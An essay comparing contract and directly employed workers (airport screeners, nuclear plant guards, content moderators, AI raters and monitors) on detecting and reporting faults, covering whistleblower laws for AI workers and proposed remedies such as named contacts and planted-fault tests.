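After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which replaced most contract screeners with federal employees. Standards for hiring, training and pay changed at the same time, so comparing the years before and after can't isolate the effect of who employed the screeners. An early review, GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening*, found little information on how well the new screeners detected threats. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those testers were probing for weaknesses, so the figure isn't comparable with the FAA's earlier figures.

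Airport screening allows a better comparison, because U.S. airports can apply to use private screeners instead of federal ones. By law, the contractors must match or exceed federal pay and benefits, meet the same hiring and training standards, and follow the same procedures. This comes closer than anything in annotation research to changing only the employer, although the airports volunteered and may differ from those that did not.

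GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared 16 airports with private screeners against the averages for similar airports from 2009 to 2011. The private airports were above average at detecting projected images in about half of the comparisons, roughly what we would expect if the employer made no difference. They were above average in most comparisons of annual recertification tests. Most of those evaluated in 2011 were below average on a covert check of how screeners instructed and treated passengers.

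GAO did not publish the size of these gaps or the results of tests with smuggled objects, and it warned that checkpoint layout and the type of traveler could explain differences. TSA's earlier studies generally found that private screeners performed as well as federal ones or better, but FEDweek reported that GAO criticized one of those studies for lacking statistical tests.

The contractors also saved no money. GAO cited an estimate that airports with private screeners would cost 3% more to run in 2011. Contracting seems to have been cheap before 2001 mainly because contractors could pay screeners little and give them little training. TSA had no reliable figures on turnover among the private screeners, who may not have stayed as long as federal ones.

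About 20 American airports now use private companies for security screening (Chappell, 2026, *Why do some U.S. airports have private security, but others use TSA?*). An initiative called Gold+ would have extended private screening to Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines (CBS News, *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative*). TSA dropped Gold+ by late August 2026 and plans to develop the existing program instead (Vasile, 2026, *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’*).

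### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Exelon, the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, used to hire the Wackenhut Corporation to guard the plant. In March 2007, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping on duty, and that colleagues woke them when supervisors made radio checks. He suggested installing cameras in the guard towers and in the "ready room", where guards wait between posts.

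The NRC Office of the Inspector General later examined what happened to this warning. The NRC's regional staff asked Exelon to investigate, although the letter accused Exelon's managers of knowing about the problem and doing too little. The agency's guidance ruled out referring complaints about a company's management to that company. The staff also left the detail about radio checks and the suggestion to watch the staging area out of their request to Exelon.

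Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that turned out to be sleeping. They interviewed no Wackenhut security managers, never visited the ready room, and found nothing. Exelon claimed to observe the guards at random, which made little sense because supervisors could not approach a guard tower unnoticed. NRC staff knew this, yet they closed the case in August after phoning the plant to ask about the radio checks.

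Meanwhile, a guard named Kerry Beal filmed his colleagues on four occasions between March and August. His video shows ten inattentive guards in the ready room. When a television reporter told the NRC about the video in September, the agency began treating the matter as a potentially significant safety issue that same day.

One NRC engineer admitted that earlier complaints, which investigators had not confirmed, may have made him less sensitive to this one. But an investigation that is unlikely to catch anyone provides little evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that guards are sleeping, and an investigation would catch them only 10% of the time. After a clean result the probability is still:

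(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Three clean results in a row, if independent, would lower it only to 42%. The same applies to an AI developer that is reassured when its monitors flag little but doesn't know how much they miss.

Outsourcing may have contributed, because Exelon was responsible for the plant but left daily supervision to Wackenhut. Working conditions also mattered. Guards spent parts of their 12-hour shifts sitting in a locked room, with a file cabinet blocking the view from outside, so supervisors could not check on them unannounced. A chronology in TMIA's *'Sleeping Guards' in the local news* notes that the NRC implicated only one of the four shifts, although all of them worked for Wackenhut. The investigators who missed the problem worked for Exelon and the NRC, not Wackenhut.

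Exelon notified Wackenhut on September 24 that it would end their contract (Crane, 2007, *Exelon Provides Notice to Wackenhut to Terminate Contract at Peach Bottom*). On November 1, Exelon took over security itself and rehired Wackenhut guards, though not Beal. By then the NRC had begun random, unannounced visits to security posts at all nuclear plants, including at night and on weekends (NRC, 2007, letter). The NRC had also reminded every plant of the rules on staying alert. If the guards stayed awake afterwards, closer inspection and the national publicity could explain it just as well as the change of employer.

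NRC's own review, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), was less critical than the Inspector General's. It concluded that more information from Exelon would probably not have changed the outcome, but found that none of the inspection procedures gave specific guidance on spotting inattentive guards. Even after the video appeared, guards from the team told NRC inspectors they did not know of any sleeping, so interviews alone would probably have failed again.

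### Barrett's case against outsourced moderation

Content moderators do a job much closer to AI monitoring, because they judge what people write and post. In 2020, Paul Barrett, then deputy director of a business and human rights center at New York University, called for Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to employ their moderators directly. About 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram at the time, most of them employed by vendors.

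Barrett shows that moderators made many mistakes, but he has little evidence that employees would have made fewer. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. At three million items a day, that would be at least 300,000 daily errors. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts that its readers thought moderators had misjudged, and the company admitted mistakes in 22. Because these were disputed cases, the 45% error rate doesn't show how often moderators usually err. Neither Zuckerberg's figure nor ProPublica's separates contractors' errors from those of employees.

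Valera Zaicev, who reviewed Russian-language posts for CPL, gives the most useful testimony in the report. In his first year he worked inside Facebook's Dublin office, where he handled 60 to 80 items a day and could ask Facebook employees who knew the region for help. CPL then moved him to its own building two miles away and raised his target to 350 items a day. This cut the time for each item from about seven minutes to less than a minute and a half, and his new supervisors did not know the local slurs or extremist groups. He thought the quality of the work declined. He worked for CPL throughout, so a change of employer cannot have been the reason. His account is better evidence that reviewers need smaller workloads and access to knowledgeable staff, though Facebook might have found it harder to take these away from its own employees.

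The accuracy scores at these sites were also unreliable, which makes them a weak basis for comparing workforces. Facebook generally set a goal of 98%. The vendor's quality auditors measured accuracy, and they also marked moderators down for choosing the wrong reason for a correct decision. At a Florida site run by the vendor Cognizant, disputes over scores sometimes ended in fistfights, according to one former worker. Another, Clifford Jeudy, estimated that he got two-thirds of his supposed errors overturned on appeal.

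Facebook's Arun Chandra, who oversaw the vendors, replied that outsourcing gave the company people who together covered almost every time zone and dozens of languages, and let it move them quickly in a crisis. Facebook also denied that its vendors enforced quotas. Barrett answered that the company could hire employees around the world and had the profits to pay for them. His proposal would also have doubled the number of moderators and given them better medical care, so an improvement in accuracy would not have shown that direct employment was responsible.

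In the worst failure he describes, moderators' language skills seem to have mattered more than whether they were contractors or employees. During the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook had at most a few moderators who could read Burmese.

Barrett repeated his call in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*, after moderators in Kenya sued Facebook, and disclosed that he had filed an affidavit for the plaintiffs. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still relies on contractors for related work. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, notes that workers at the Dublin firm Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026 over pay and union recognition. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten content removals might have been mistakes, but that figure includes automated decisions, so it doesn't show whether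 the human reviewers had improved.

### Who reviews AI conversations

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, it routes the conversation to a small team trained in its usage policies. The team can ban accounts, and the company may contact the police about an imminent threat. OpenAI did not say in that statement whether the reviewers were employees or contractors, how long their training lasted, or what share of real threats they missed. Google tells Gemini users in its privacy notice that its human reviewers include people from outside service providers.

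Employees find some of these decisions hard as well. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated in 2025 whether to alert Canadian police about a user who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the account but decided the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Because the company had already found the case, a lower miss rate would not have helped. A clearer or lower threshold might have helped, though it would also have led to more reports about people who posed no danger.

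Much more is publicly known about the contractors who rate Google's live products, thanks mainly to the workers themselves. They judge and moderate answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. This is mostly quality review, but it can also expose harmful answers. Many work for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that had about 1,400 raters in May 2025, according to The Nation (2025). Google also buys rating work from Accenture and used to buy it from Appen, according to The Guardian.

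Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, told the Guardian that her job title and description didn't mention content moderation, and that nobody warned her she would see distressing material. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and her employer gave her no mental health support. Casilli quotes her account in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater's account can't show how GlobalLogic prepares the others, but someone who doesn't expect to moderate content is unlikely to have trained for it.

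GlobalLogic has also used two employment arrangements for the same kind of work. It began in 2023 with "super raters", including writers and teachers, who checked and rewrote AI answers. Full-time super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while people it later hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Workers allege that the company has gradually replaced experienced raters with lower-paid ones, and it laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. If the allegation is true, Google may be losing the raters who know its products best.

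## Whether contract workers can report problems

Raters and monitors who know a product well can improve it only if someone acts on what they notice. A developer's employee can often go straight to the person who wrote the instructions, but a vendor's worker usually has to tell a team lead. The report then has to pass through the vendor's project manager and whoever buys the data at the developer before it reaches the people training the model, and it can get lost at any of these steps.

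### Where a warning gets lost

Many workers don't know which company would need to hear about a problem. Katya, who scored chatbot conversations for Mercor, heard managers refer only to "the client", and nobody told her what her first project was for. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's feature, workers who find out the client's name aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. People are so worried about breaking these rules that on public forums they invent codenames for projects that already have codenames, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

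Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since competitors and attackers could use a list of the prompts that defeat a model. But a confidentiality rule can bar workers from telling outsiders about problems while still letting them tell the client. When the client is anonymous, workers can't tell it about problems, and people on two projects for the same developer can't discover that they have seen the same fault.

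A worker's output often goes first to a reviewer, who checks it against the instructions. If an instruction is wrong, a worker who departs from it appears to be making a mistake. Unless the task has a comment box that somebody reads, the worker can object only by accepting a lower score. The Outlier freelancer who lost marks for a correct business answer was in this position.

Projects can also end before anyone acts on a warning. In the account excerpted by Longreads (2026), Ruth Fowler describes how the work interface and the Slack channel disappeared and she lost access to the project's Google documents, all without a message. Mercor, also quoted by Longreads, responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". A worker who has been collecting examples of a fault loses the examples and the contacts to report them to, perhaps just as the developer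 starts training on the data.

Finally, workers may say nothing because they want the next assignment. Chris, a television writer working for Mercor, sometimes saw people mention on Slack that a difficult task had taken longer than the limit, and the next day they were gone. He couldn't know whether that was why, but he began switching off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and he finished slow tasks without pay. The project's records would then have made the time limit look long enough. A retail specialist whose limit fell from eight hours a task to three and a half also switched off the tracker, and secretly asked chatbots to help write her prompts. The people setting the limits did not learn that the limits were too short, and the client got AI-assisted work, which the vendor had promised to prevent.

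The best way to get more warnings through depends on how many people see the fault. Suppose each worker who sees it speaks up with probability a, and all their reports go to one manager, who passes the matter on with probability b. If n workers see the fault and decide independently, the chance that the developer hears of it is:

b × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The table starts with workers who speak up 10% of the time and a manager who passes on half of what they report.

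| Situation | One worker sees the fault | Twenty workers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 44% |
| Workers are twice as likely to speak up | 10% | 49% |
| The manager passes everything on | 10% | 88% |

A misleading instruction affects everyone on a project, so only a few workers need the courage to report it, and the manager's willingness to speak up matters most. But a dangerous conversation may appear in only one monitor's queue, so that monitor's willingness to speak up matters as much as the manager's.

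### Raters who lost work after speaking up

The best-known recent allegations of retaliation come from GlobalLogic, whose staff rate Google's AI products. WIRED reported in September 2025 that two workers had filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who organize. One said the company had fired him for bringing up pay transparency, and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues. A rater who lost his job that August asked why and was told it was a "ramp-down on the project". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

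These complaints were about pay and conditions, not dangerous answers, and the allegations of retaliation are hard to prove when a company is cutting jobs anyway. If a vendor lays off 15% of its raters at random, a group of twelve outspoken raters will lose about two on average. Their colleagues can't tell whether those two were picked by chance, and may keep quiet even if nobody was punished for speaking out.

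An older case is closer to a safety warning. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard for a subsidiary of the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard dangerous. Within weeks his employer dismissed him and five other raters who had campaigned over working conditions, citing business reasons. Kerry Beal, who filmed the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, also lost his job there.

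These cases show that speaking up can be risky for contract workers, but they don't show that it is riskier for them than for employees. No published study seems to have compared how often the two groups report the same fault.

### Whether employees are freer to speak

Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, and some have far more to lose than contract workers do. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover shares they have yet to earn, and that employees on work visas may also fear losing the right to stay in the country.

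A freelancer with several clients risks much less by annoying one of them. Fowler, who worked for several platforms, published her account under her own name. Freelancers may also feel less loyalty, since someone who has never met the client's staff has no friendships or promotion at stake. But most of the workers in Dzieza's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Like many workers, Chris had no other clients, and Mercor was his only source of income.

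A contract worker who is willing to report a problem may still know little about it. A rater sees single conversations or rubrics and can't find out whether the developer already knows about a fault or has fixed it. An employee can look at other cases, ask a colleague and see whether anything changed. Contracting probably limits what workers know and whom they can reach more consistently than it limits their willingness to speak.

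### Who the whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The newest American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, protect contract workers less than employees.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Freelancer hired by the developer | Vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No protection | None under the AI provisions, but general state law restrains the vendor |
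| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None in the Act, but general labor law applies | None in the Act; general law covers reports about the vendor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No protection | Vendor may not punish reports that a developer broke the Act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Protection | Protection |
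| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Protection | Protection from the vendor, but weak for warnings given to the developer |

California's law gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what happened to each report. The law also protects other employees who report legal violations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that contractors have neither form of protection, although developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for a long time might persuade a court that they are really an employee, which is another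 reason the misclassification suits against data vendors matter.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill banned retaliation against whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), but the final version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such section. Freelancers may still be better off in New York than in California, because New York's general whistleblower law, New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, counts individual independent contractors as employees. It also covers dangers to public health and safety even when no law is broken. However, the law applies to the practices of the worker's own employer, and a court might decide that the employer of someone hired through Mercor is Mercor, not the AI developer.

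The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definition of a covered employee. Legislators had an alternative in a separate bill, HB 3506, which would have included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks. The state's general Whistleblower Act also excludes independent contractors, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*. However, the act's test for who counts as an independent contractor is strict, so some nominal freelancers may qualify as employees.

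SB 315 seems to protect an annotation company's employee who reports a developer. It amends the Whistleblower Act so that no employer may punish an employee for reporting, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law, and the wording doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. The Whistleblower Act also protects some disclosures to a supervisor at an organization that has a contract with the employer, which could include a vendor's client. This protection covers only complaints about the employer's own practices, such as a vendor hiding dangerous answers from the client.

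The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is the broadest of these laws. It covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, and a confidentiality clause can't override it. Since August 2, 2026, it has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It is less clear how it would help someone labeling data in Nairobi for a vendor with no European office.

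The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former independent contractors, and no contract could waive their rights. It defines an employer as anyone who pays the worker, so it would also protect a vendor's staff from retaliation by the vendor. The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, Congress, or someone with authority at their own employer. Because that definition makes the vendor the employer, a vendor's worker who reports directly to the developer would have no clear protection, even though only the developer can fix the model.

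Gitau and colleagues find a similar gap for staff of outside evaluation bodies, who work for neither the developer nor one of its paid vendors. They want the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to bind any company that can influence that person's work. Congress has passed similar protections before. Federal law protects employees of government contractors and subcontractors, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that a law against shareholder fraud protects employees of a public company's contractors.

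The bill was still with a Senate committee when Legisletter's *S. 1792* was updated on June 5, 2026. Even if it passes, its main remedy, double back pay, may do little for people on short projects. A freelancer who works 15 hours a week at $50 an hour would lose $2,250 by missing the last three weeks of a project. They would receive $4,500 plus legal costs, after possibly years of litigation.

Most of what raters notice would fall outside the state AI laws anyway. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A rater who sees a chatbot encourage one person to commit suicide, or who thinks a rubric rewards false medical advice, has not found such a risk. Whistleblower law is a last resort for serious cases, so raters also need a contact who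 responds when they report ordinary faults.

### Platform rules in Europe and at the ILO

European rules on platform work could make it harder for vendors to drop workers without explanation. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers online work as well as delivery and driving, so it probably applies to data platforms that use software to monitor or assign work in the EU. Only a person, not an algorithm, may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. Workers can ask for a review and should get an answer within two weeks. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, which would help them discuss a strange instruction.

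These rights would have helped Juan, the Venezuelan who never learned why he lost his account, if he had worked in Europe. But a platform can give "the project ended" as its reason for closing an account. The directive protects workers who use their rights under it, which doesn't cover everyone who criticizes a client's guidelines. It also does little about training in the task itself.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, agreed in 2025 to draw up a convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The convention can't yet protect any rater, because ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, and then bind only the countries that ratify.

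### Contacts, paid time and direct hiring

The simplest remedy is to give workers a named person at the developer who can answer questions and change the instructions. Anthropic's Upwork reviewers had something close to this in 2022, and so did Valera Zaicev while he worked inside Facebook's Dublin office. A developer that wants to stay anonymous could still offer a contact under a codename.

Developers need to pay contract workers for the time they spend asking questions, or those on piece rates will not ask any. Forty raters who each work 20 hours a week at $50 an hour cost $40,000 a week. Paying each of them for another 15 minutes a week to ask questions and report problems would add $500, or 1.25%. If one rater reports a misleading instruction before a batch is finished, the developer could easily save more than it spends.

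The new state laws will create a partial substitute. New York and Illinois will require developers that release a frontier model to publish a way for anyone to contact them. Both states will also let the public report critical safety incidents to a government office, though the office need not review those reports. A rater could use either route, but would have to know or guess whose model it is to contact the developer. The rater would also have no promise of confidentiality from the vendor if the vendor found out about the report.

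Partnership on AI's sourcing guidelines, first published in 2022, ask developers to pay at least a local living wage, test tasks in a pilot, provide clear instructions and communicate regularly with workers. A case study describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted the guidelines, but it doesn't measure whether workers reported more faults or made fewer errors. Okolo and Tano would go further and have annotators help write the guidelines they work from and unions negotiate for them. They offer no evidence on results either, but giving annotators a role in writing guidelines is promising, because people who helped write an instruction should find it easier to say it's wrong. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be able to organize without fear of breaking confidentiality agreements.

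Direct hiring lets workers report problems to the developer without going through a vendor, and it puts American workers under laws that cover only a developer's employees. It doesn't guarantee that managers will listen, as red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues found. Direct hiring is also a poor fit for short projects, but it makes more sense for monitors and long-serving reviewers, who see rare and serious problems and work year-round.

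A developer could find out which of these remedies works by planting faults, as airports do to test their screeners. It would insert a contradictory instruction or an obviously dangerous answer into the work, then record whether a report reached the right person and how long it took. If employees reported 14 of 20 planted faults and a vendor's workers reported 4 of 20 similar ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could then give the vendor's workers a named contact and paid time for questions, and repeat the test before deciding whether it needed to hire them directly.
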